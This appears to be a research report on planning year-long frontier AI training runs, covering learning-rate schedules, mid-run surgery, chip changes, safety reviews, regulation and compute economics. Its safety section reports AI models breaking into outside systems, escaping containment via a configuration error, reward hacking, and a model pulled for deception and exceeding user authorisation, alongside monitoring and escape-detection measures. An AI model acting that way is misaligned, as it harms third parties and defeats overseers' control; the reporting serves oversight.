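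The developer can now continue at the low learning rate, where the model improves only slowly, or raise the rate again. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) explains that raising it makes the loss jump and take a long time to recover. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) also warns that a run resumed after its cosine curve ends does worse than one with a curve of the right length.

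The warmup–stable–decay schedule described earlier avoids most of this, because the learning rate falls only during a short cooldown at the end. To extend a run that has already cooled down, engineers go back to the checkpoint from just before the cooldown and continue at the full learning rate. They lose only the training done during the cooldown, and they can still release the cooled model.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine schedule for a 210-million-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 46.2 across standard tests with a cooldown and 46.3 with a cosine schedule. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown over just the last 5% nearly matched the cosine schedule.

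This also reduces a drawback of long runs, which is that the developer has nothing new to release until the end. The developer can branch off the main run at months 3, 6 and 9, cool each branch down and release the result. If each cooldown takes 5% of the days trained so far, the three branches occupy the cluster for about 27 days in total. At 20%, they would take 108 days, which is probably too many.

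The flexibility may slightly worsen the results. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds in simulations that, with a perfectly tuned peak rate, the best schedule lowers the learning rate throughout the run. The best constant rate can also depend on how much data the developer plans to use, so a planner still needs a rough idea of the run's length.

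DeepSeek's practice is more cautious than the small experiments suggest is necessary. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company trained that model on 45 trillion tokens, holding the learning rate constant for the first 28 trillion, lowering it over the next 12 trillion and keeping it low for the rest. In a year-long run with the same proportions, the rate would start to fall on day 227, so the developer would have to settle the end date more than four months ahead.

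### Changing the data and the context length

Developers already change the data mix during training, usually according to a plan. *Think Twice* (2026) describes the small Metis-1.6 models, which trained on about 805 billion tokens in three phases. The first 69% of the tokens came from broad web text, books, articles and code. The next 26% had more mathematics, science and software engineering, and the last 5% was carefully chosen technical prose, proofs and reference works. In a year-long run, the same schedule would change the mix on about days 252 and 347.

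When data arrives too late for the small experiments, engineers can test it on the model itself. They branch off from a checkpoint, cool one copy down with the new data and another without it, and compare the two.

Developers must decide when to use new data that arrives during a run. Caccia, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Anytime Learning at Macroscale*, fed data to models in large chunks and varied how long they waited before training. Models often had a lower error over the whole period when the researchers waited for a few chunks and mixed them than when they used each chunk as soon as it arrived. The language model had only four chunks of about 440 million words. The models also typically went over the same chunk several times, whereas a frontier run uses most of its text once or twice. Still, adding new data every few months in a well-mixed batch looks safer than adding it daily.

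Context length usually grows in stages too, because each step takes more compute when the texts are long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek started with texts of 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and finally 1 million within a single pretraining run. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash started at 64,000 and went to 1 million about three quarters of the way through.

### Adding and replacing chips

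The earlier formula for hardware swapping assumed that new chips join the run on the day they arrive. If a year-long run starts on 100,000 chips and gains another 100,000 of the same kind after six months, it gets 1.5 times the compute it would have had without them. The simplest way to use the new chips is to load more copies of the model onto them and enlarge the batch, which works well up to the critical batch size.

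Berner and colleagues report that during the training of OpenAI Five, the number of chips adjusting the model's parameters varied between 480 and 1,536, and OpenAI's team changed the batch size many times as that number changed.

Mixing old and new chips is harder, because when all the chips work in step, the run goes at the speed of the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Google DeepMind developed partly for this problem. It divides the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model. The groups train separately, and a central program regularly combines their parameters, one piece at a time. The program doesn't wait for groups that are slow or have failed, and it gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

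The researchers tested this by keeping a run's total computation fixed and letting extra groups join for half of it. With four times as many groups in that half, the run should ideally take 62.5% of its normal time (0.5 + 0.5/4). It took 62% with the new method and 80% with the usual one, in which the whole cluster trains in step. Doubling the groups cut the time to 75% with the new method but didn't shorten it with the usual one. The new method's times match the ideal at every size tested, so they may be calculated rather than measured.

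In another test, half the groups ran on TPUv5p chips and half on a different kind of Google chip, and the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest. When each update waited for every group, the chips were busy only 84% of the time. Updating as soon as any one group was ready kept all the chips busy, but the model was clearly worse. Adding a brief wait for the other groups restored the quality without idling the chips.

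That model had 2 billion parameters, and the largest in the study had 9 billion. A planner could therefore count on adding more chips of the same kind, but should rehearse mixing chip generations before relying on it.

### Changing the architecture

The architecture is the hardest part to change, because the existing parameters were trained for the old one, but some changes are possible. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes replacing the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, in a model that DeepSeek had already finished. The old mechanism related each token to every earlier one, while the new one uses a small added component to select 2,048 of them, so long texts take much less computation to process.

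DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained only the new component, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the old attention. It then switched to the new mechanism and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The model did about as well as before on standard tests. The change took less than 3% as many tokens as DeepSeek later used to pretrain its larger V4 model. DeepSeek planned a similar switch for V4 from the start.

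Engineers can also enlarge a network without changing what it does. Suppose part of a network has one input x, one inner unit y and one output z:

y = 2x + 1

z = 4y + 5

If x is 3, then y is 7 and z is 33. Now the engineers add a second inner unit, u, with random numbers on its input side and a zero on its output side:

u = 0.5x − 2

z = 4y + 0 × u + 5

The output is still 33, and the output for every other input is also unchanged. But the new unit can learn. With x at 3, u is −0.5, so changing the zero would change the output, and training will change it if that reduces the error. If the engineers had put zeros on both sides, changing any one of the new numbers would have had no effect, and training would have left them all at zero.

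### OpenAI Five's ten months of surgery

OpenAI Five is the nearest precedent for a run that engineers kept changing for most of a year. Between June 2018 and April 2019, the team successfully made over twenty changes, which it called surgeries, or about one every two weeks. Other attempts failed. Some changes came from the team's own experiments, and others added parts of the game that it had left out at first. The rest followed new versions of Dota 2 released by its developer, Valve. The team moved the run to the last of these versions eight days before the match against the world champions.

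After each surgery, the program was supposed to play as well as before. For many changes, the team used the method in the example above. A new input, such as the time until a certain creature appears, started with a weight of zero, so it did not affect play until training changed that weight. The network grew from 43 million to about 159 million parameters, almost entirely through one surgery in August 2018 that doubled its memory layer.

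That surgery could not preserve the program's behaviour exactly, because the layer feeds its output back into itself. The team instead gave the new connections small random values, as large as possible without noticeably weakening the program's play.

The team had to introduce new actions and rules gradually. When it gave the program control of an action that a fixed script had performed, the program at first used the action badly and changed its whole strategy to suit games full of such mistakes. The team therefore slowly raised the share of training games with a new feature from 0% to 100%, and went back if the program got weaker. The team also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours after a surgery so that the optimiser's running averages could adjust to the new network.

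These methods could add parts to the network but rarely remove them. Unneeded inputs stayed in the network with constant values. A set of 128 parameters left over from an abandoned experiment was making the program worse. When a team member happened to set them to zero, the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one.

### Rerun

After the match, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final network and the final version of the game. Berner and colleagues give two end dates for this run. The one that fits the reported two months is 12 July 2019, which makes the run 55 days long.

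| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar duration | 296 days | 55 days |
| Compute, in petaFLOP/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each) | 770 up to the match, 820 in all | 150 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute, counting only the chips that adjusted the parameters, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a weaker standard, so the surgeries had probably done some lasting harm.

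Without surgery, however, the team could hardly have kept improving one program for ten months. Starting again after each of twenty changes, at two months a time, would have taken 40 months, although in practice the team would have made fewer changes. Rerun also depended on what the team had learned from training OpenAI Five. The two together used 970 petaFLOP/s-days, so Rerun's compute alone understates what it took to arrive at the final recipe.

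Even then, retraining ran into an unexpected problem. With every item in the game available from the start, one of them, a sword called Divine Rapier, could make the program play progressively worse. The original run had added the sword late and avoided the problem.

Rerun is a reason for a developer to choose a later, shorter run over a year-long one. The case is stronger if small experiments or rivals will produce the better recipe anyway, and weaker if only the year-long run can reveal what is wrong with the recipe.

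### How much of this applies to language models

OpenAI Five was thousands of times smaller than a frontier language model, and its training task changed much more. Most of the surgeries dealt with new items, actions and information in a game that kept changing. Predicting the next token remains the same task all year, so a language model needs fewer forced changes. A fresh start would therefore probably save less than the fivefold saving from Rerun.

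Checking a change may be harder with a language model, though. The Dota team could see within days whether a surgery had made its model win fewer games. Engineers can measure a language model's loss just as quickly, but the loss may not show that the model has become worse at a particular task.

The comparison is closest in reinforcement learning, where developers add new tasks, tools and scoring rules during training. Introducing them gradually and going back if scores fall should work there too.

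Evidence on growing a network during training is limited and not very encouraging. Caccia and colleagues tried three ways to do it with small models, and none beat simpler methods with a fixed architecture. A planner should still probably start with the full-size network and reserve surgery for improvements that cannot wait.

### When an altered run still counts as one

If engineers can replace the chips, the data and part of the network, it is no longer obvious what makes the training a single run. Continuing from the same parameters is not enough, because developers often build on one another's models. The developers of the coding model Composer 2 started from another company's model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further, mostly on code (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) presents two models that continue from Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with extra training in Southeast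 Asian languages. Few people would say that either team had carried out the original run.

As a practical test, a changed run is still the same run if the same developer keeps training the same parameters towards one final model, without finishing an earlier model and starting a new project from it.

| Case | What continued | One run? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | The same model, through planned stages | Yes |
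| OpenAI Five | The same model, through unplanned surgeries | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A finished model, with new attention | No, a new run from an old model |
| Composer 2 | Another developer's finished model | No |
| KataGo's kata1 | The games, while the networks changed | No |

Whether continued training counts as one run or several affects forecasts of when the first year-long run will happen. Suppose a developer trains a model for three months, releases it, and continues training from its checkpoint, releasing a new model every three months. The fourth model would have a year of training behind it. For models fine-tuned from a published one, Epoch AI's rule leaves out the earlier model's training time, and by that rule its database would show four runs of about 90 days. If developers start to work this way, recorded run lengths could stay flat while the total training time behind each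 model grows.

Published compute figures can also understate what a project used, because they usually leave out everything before the last fresh start. Berner and colleagues point out that after five months, they could have either modified the existing model or started again. The project would have used the same total compute either way, but the usual count would have been lower if they had started again.

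The limit on run length also depends on how a run is defined, because it comes from what a developer cannot change during the run. If developers can add every better method as soon as it is ready, the best length rises from 8.6 to about 17 months, by the same arithmetic used earlier for data that can be added at any time. OpenAI Five's surgeries fell well short of that, so the limit for a run that engineers keep changing probably lies between those two figures. Anyone forecasting a year-long run should therefore state whether the year includes training done before an earlier release.

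## Safety tests and approvals before and during a run

Every checkpoint contains a working model, and the later checkpoints of a year-long run may be more capable than any model on sale. Someone could steal them months before release, or the developer's own staff could start using them. During reinforcement learning, the model may also act through software tools while it trains. A test just before release would come too late for these risks, so the developer needs tests during training and rules about who may stop the run.

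OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, when a few staff tried it, in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and closer monitoring. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) reports that, for its later model Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment test (a check that the model behaves as intended) that the model had to pass before more staff could use it.

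### When to test

A developer can schedule safety tests after a fixed time, after a fixed growth in effective compute, or when the model reaches a capability threshold. The first company policies relied mainly on effective compute. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's original rule required a test at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold rise between tests, and Google DeepMind's allowed a sixfold rise. Both also required tests about every three months to cover improvements made after pretraining.

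*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued for short intervals between safety tests. It said that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability might appear within a threefold increase.

The table shows how these rules apply to the year-long run on 100,000 chips if the developer trained its previous model in the 90-day run on the same cluster and the new recipe is three times as efficient. On these assumptions, the new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 30 and finishes with about 12 times as much.

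| Test after | Tests fall on days | Days from the last test to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 91, 182, 274 | 91 |
| Twofold rise | 60, 120, 240 | 125 |
| Fourfold rise | 120 | 245 |
| Sixfold rise | 180 | 185 |

On a fixed cluster, each doubling of effective compute takes twice as long as the one before, so the gaps between tests are longest when the model is most capable. Effective compute is also a poor guide to when to test during RL, because a little extra training can improve a model a great deal. Testing at set time intervals is safer for that stage.

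The tests can use the cooled branches described earlier. A checkpoint taken at the full learning rate does worse than a finished model would, so testing it directly could make the model look safer than it is.

OpenAI has more recently proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a threshold. The main measure would be perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss.

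In the earlier scaling-law example, the year-long run would reach a perplexity of 6.0 on about day 164. The loss falls so slowly by then that a forecast error of 0.005 would move the date to day 116 or day 235, so a planner could not book reviewers for a particular week. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

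### What the companies' frameworks require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that such policies typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development. The three companies below differ in how much of this applies to training itself.

| Developer | Before and during training | Who reviews |
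|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release; stronger safeguards during development for the most dangerous capabilities | An internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Automated checks of RL tasks before and during a run, with people deciding on the flagged ones | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, in high-risk cases |
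| Google DeepMind | Tests for early signs of critical capabilities, and a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold | Internal safety councils, which approve the plan |

The OpenAI row is based on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The company has been rewriting its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, since August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The information on reviewers at the other two companies comes from *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, and the reviewers may have changed since.

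Anthropic checks RL tasks as a working practice, which it has described publicly, but its formal policy has become looser. In February 2026 the company withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework puts its most detailed reviews before release and before some large internal deployments.

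Some decisions to stop cannot wait for a committee. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. If such a pause happened once a week and lasted six hours, a year-long run would lose 13 days.

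OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. If three quarters of an RL stage's compute goes into generating the model's attempts, and all of those attempts are monitored, the stage needs 15% more compute. On the same chips, 90 days of RL would then take about 104 days.

### Safety cases for RL runs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers could use them to justify developing a system, including training it, as well as deploying it.

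On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company treats a full safety case as something to work towards, because nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

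1. The training team explains how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
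4. During the run, a priority alert that nobody answers in time pauses training automatically. If a new problem undermines the safety case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it.

OpenAI has not said how long these steps take. The training team can write much of the first case while contractors finish the site, but it can gather some of the evidence only after training has begun. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants to test its containment by letting checkpoints from frontier runs try to break out of it.

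The guidelines cover only RL. A run with nine months of pretraining and three of RL might need one or two safety cases, near the end. A run that alternates between RL and testing all year would need more, and each would be another chance for a veto. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

### The stoppages of 2026

Stoppages for safety reasons were mostly a theoretical risk for planners until the summer of 2026.

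| Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
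| Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | A delay of six weeks |

The first two followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring, and ran smaller training jobs while the largest run was on hold. It has not said when that run would otherwise have started, so the length of the delay is unknown. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

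The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of its own agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown ways to escape and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. More such pauses are therefore quite possible.

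An RL environment is a set of tasks, with software and scoring, in which a model practises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused its riskier RL environments while it built a program to detect and block escape attempts. Anthropic had started looking for incidents of its own after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so a fault at one company can interrupt training at another. InfoCom reported that Anthropic said the later delay to pretraining was unrelated to any security incident.

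OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses would together have lengthened a three-month RL stage by 25 days, or 28%. The few months in which they occurred may have been unusually bad. But a year-long run is exposed to such events for four times as long as a three-month one, and a planner cannot predict which stage they will interrupt.

Anthropic had also dealt with smaller problems earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. A freeze like this doesn't have to leave chips idle, but it keeps new tasks out of a run that may need them.

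### Halting for reviews or testing alongside

Suppose a developer pauses a year-long run four times for two-week reviews. The pauses add 56 days, so the run takes 421 days instead of 365, or about 15% longer. At the earlier figure of $14 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, the pauses cost about $800 million. The developer could recover some of that money by using the chips for experiments during the reviews, but the run would still take 421 days.

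If training continues during the reviews and they find nothing, the run loses no days. If a review finds a fault in the tested checkpoint, the engineers may have to return to it and discard up to two weeks of training. Any repair takes equally long whether or not training was halted for the review, so even after a failed review the run loses no more time than it would have by halting. If one review in four fails, the developer can expect to lose about 14 days over the year, compared with 56 if training halts for every review.

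Training through those two weeks could make a dangerous model more capable. The change is small in pretraining, where two more weeks add about 15% to the model's compute after three months and 5% after nine. But in RL, a model can pick up bad habits within days, as Mythos Preview did, and it may have tools it could use to do harm. A sensible compromise would be to test alongside pretraining and halt for a review before RL begins, since one two-week halt adds only 4% to a year-long run.

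Some reviews take too long to pause a run for them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an agreement under which six people from Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, will work inside OpenAI for four months with access to selected training checkpoints. A three-month run might end before such a team reported, but a year-long run leaves time to act on its findings.

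Even a thorough review can miss severe misalignment. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. A developer that relies on four reviews a year therefore also needs continuous monitoring between them.

A model can also fail just before release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more often went beyond what users had authorised. The company hopes to reuse the base model for further RL, according to a Wall Street Journal interview cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the same happened after a year-long run, the developer might lose the months spent on RL but keep the pretrained model.

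### Notice to governments

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to give notice of large models but not to get permission to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, a company that will offer such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the company learns that it will.

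The second date exists because training takes considerable planning, according to Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble. That planning includes allocating computing resources in advance, so a company can know before training ends that its model will pass the threshold.

The year-long run on 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day and finish with about 130 times that amount. The developer could hardly claim not to have known this before the run started, so the two weeks for giving notice probably begin when it commits the chips, which may be many months before the start. Training does not have to wait for a reply, so the notice adds no time to the schedule. The Act also requires the developer of such a model to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing it.

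California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the same run would pass on day 29. The law applies from the start of training if the developer intends to use that much. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. During a year-long run, those assessments may have to cover checkpoints that staff are using long before release. California does not require approval before training either.

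## Putting the schedule together

Suppose two developers decide on 1 January 2027 to train a model in a main run of 12 calendar months. The first already has a cluster of 100,000 chips. It might need 12 months of preparation, 12 of training and three to six of RL and final tests, or 27–30 months in all. The second needs a new gigawatt site, which takes 24 months to build and test. If its researchers prepare the recipe during that time, its project takes 39–42 months. Judging by Colossus 2, a gigawatt site holds about a million H100 equivalents, so the second developer waits an extra year for about ten times the compute.

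These dates are illustrative and use round numbers. They are useful mainly for finding the critical path, the chain of steps in which every lost month delays the release by a month. Other steps have slack, meaning they can slip somewhat before they delay anything.

### A developer that already has the chips

| Step | Dates | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments and scaling laws | January to June 2027 | None |
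| Trial runs on part of the cluster | July to September 2027 | None |
| Moving other work off the cluster | Any three months before October 2027 | 6 months |
| Collecting the first half of the data | January to September 2027 | 3 months |
| Full-size rehearsal with a frozen recipe | October to December 2027 | None |
| Main run | January to December 2028 | None |
| Collecting the second half of the data | October 2027 to March 2028 | 3 months |
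| Writing the safety case for RL | July to September 2028 | 3 months |
| RL and final tests | January to March (or June) 2029 | None |
| Release | 1 April to 1 July 2029 | |

Nearly all the steps that involve training are on the critical path, because each one needs the results of the one before. The schedule allows twelve months for preparation, which is about how long GPT-4.5's took. The data preparation has slack because the run doesn't reach the second half of the data until July 2028.

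This model trains for more than a year by Epoch AI's definition, which counts every stage. A developer that wants to fit all the training into 12 months could pretrain for nine months, do RL for three, and release the model about three months earlier.

### A developer that has to build a site

| Step | Dates | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, power and cooling | January 2027 to September 2028 | None |
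| Delivery of the chips in batches | March to September 2028 | None for the last batch |
| Small experiments and trial runs | Nine months of work, due by October 2028 | 12 months |
| Acceptance tests and full-size rehearsal | October to December 2028 | None |
| Main run | January to December 2029 | None |
| RL and final tests | January to March (or June) 2030 | None |
| Release | 1 April to 1 July 2030 | |

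The schedule allows 21 months for construction, on the assumption that the developer already has land, permits and reserved power equipment on the first day. Even then, 21 months is slightly optimistic, because in November 2026 Epoch AI put the build time for a gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years, or about 25 months. With that build time and three months of tests and rehearsal, the main run would start in May 2029 and the project would take 43–46 months. Epoch AI's build times range from 1 to 3.6 years, which would put the length of the project between 30 and 64 months.

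The recipe has a year of slack, which the researchers should use to keep experimenting. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a recipe frozen in October 2027 would need three times as much compute to match the performance of one frozen in October 2028.

A developer would do better to use the first building for trial runs than to start the main run there as soon as it opens. Suppose a quarter of the site is ready a year early and the main run starts there, with the same end date. The run gets 25% more compute but has to use a recipe that is a year older. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, its effective compute is only 1.25/3, or 42%, of what it would have been with the later start. If they improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it is 83%.

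### Which delays move the release date

The next table changes one step at a time and gives the delay to the release in months.

| What goes wrong | Developer with a cluster | Developer that builds |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments take three months longer | 3 | 0 |
| A trial run fails and the team repeats it | 3 | 0 |
| The second half of the data is three months late | 0 | 0 |
| Transformers arrive six months late | 0 | 6 |
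| The last chips arrive three months late | 0 | 3 |
| Failures leave 88% of the time for training, and the developer extends the run to make up for it | 1.6 | 1.6 or more |
| OpenAI's two timed training pauses of 2026 (25 days) happen again | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The model fails its final tests and needs three more months of RL | 3 | 3 |

The 88% is the earlier estimate for partial restarts on 100,000 chips with a failure every 30 minutes. A cluster of a million H100 equivalents would probably fail more often.

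When steps run in parallel, their delays overlap. If the transformers arrive six months late and the chips three months late, the site opens six months late. The team can use those six months to improve the training recipe, which would make training 1.7 times as efficient if efficiency triples each year, but any chips already delivered would stand idle.

Steps done in parallel can also delay the training run, which has to wait for the slowest of them. If the power, the building and the chips each have an independent 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three will be is only 34%. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, therefore advises planners to use date ranges. By its count, developers once claimed that nearly 600 data-centre projects totalling over 30 GW would open in 2026, but about 200 totalling 10 GW now look likely to. SynMax has a product to sell, but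 Uptime Institute's forecast for giant projects is broadly consistent with this.

### Why longer projects could slow the growth of compute

In an article published on 5 September 2025, Epoch AI argued that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows how much a far larger model would earn, and hardware on a thousand times today's scale would cost at least a thousand times as much. According to Epoch AI, investors will therefore pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and wait to see how well the resulting models sell before deciding on the next increase. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

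Each increase also takes longer than the one before. A developer can rent a $30 million cluster almost at once, but a $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. The second sum is four tenfold steps above the first, which fits Epoch AI's rule of about one extra year per step. The rule is loose, since near its end Epoch AI's article compares 4 months per step with 8 rather than 12.

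If developers scale tenfold every t years, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/t) a year.

| Time between tenfold steps | Growth per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years | About 5× | 4.2 years |
| 2 years | 3.2× | 6 years |
| 3 years | 2.2× | 9 years |

If the time between steps increased by a year each time, from 1.4 years to 2.4 and then 3.4, growing a thousandfold would take 7.2 years.

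The largest training systems have grown at about the two-year pace. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, the clusters of 100,000 H100s from 2024, and OpenAI's Abilene site as planned for 2026. Peak speed rose about 14-fold from the first to the second and about 11-fold from the second to the third, or about 3.55 times a year. Training compute has grown faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020, partly because runs also became longer.

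Slower hardware growth would make year-long runs more attractive. Training for a year instead of three months gives four times the compute, which is 0.6 of a tenfold step on a log scale. If hardware takes 1.4 years to grow tenfold, a developer can instead wait 10 months for four times the chips and then train for three months, finishing only a month after the year-long run and with a newer training recipe. If tenfold growth takes three years, the wait is 22 months, and the year-long run finishes 13 months sooner.

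Epoch AI applied its rule to OpenAI, which at the time probably had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035. The five-year delay is hard to reproduce, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, and adding a year for each gives about two years. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate, and the date depends heavily on how one adds them up.

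The argument applies to a developer's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. The compute used for a training run doesn't always grow with the stock. For example, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its stock was growing.

### Spending since the article appeared

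The argument fails if developers don't wait for results. Suppose each project takes 30 months and costs four times as much as the one before, and a developer starts a new one every 12 months. After the first release, the developer releases a new model every year, however long each project takes. But it has to start the third project in month 24, six months before the first model goes on sale. By then it has committed 21 times the cost of the first project (1 + 4 + 16).

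Lenders have recently accepted risks of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders then committed nearly all of it as debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. About $15 billion of the debt pays for five data-centre projects, so builders can work on several sites at once.

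The lenders were still cautious. They committed $34.5 billion for the chips but pay it out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives, so that there is always enough to seize if Anthropic stops paying. Because the stages depend on deliveries, they don't give lenders a chance to stop if a model disappoints. The chip designer Broadcom also agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that part and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't support and which they would recover last.

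Investors can also judge demand by revenue from existing models, without waiting for the next one. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

Spending has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed it would even without longer lead times. At 2.2-fold annual growth, OpenAI's compute spending would have risen from about $13 billion a year in mid-2025 to $29 billion in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports planned spending of $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic has also made commitments much further ahead. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*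 reports deals worth about 13 times what the company now spends in a year.

This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but not against a later one. The article is only 15 months old, and a gigawatt site usually takes longer than that to build. Before it appeared, developers had already decided to build much of the capacity that opened in 2026. The sites they are starting now should open around 2028 and will provide a clearer test.

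The industry as a whole is growing more slowly than its leaders, which can outgrow it only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies with 20% of the world's AI compute quadruple their capacity each year while the world's capacity triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than chip production.

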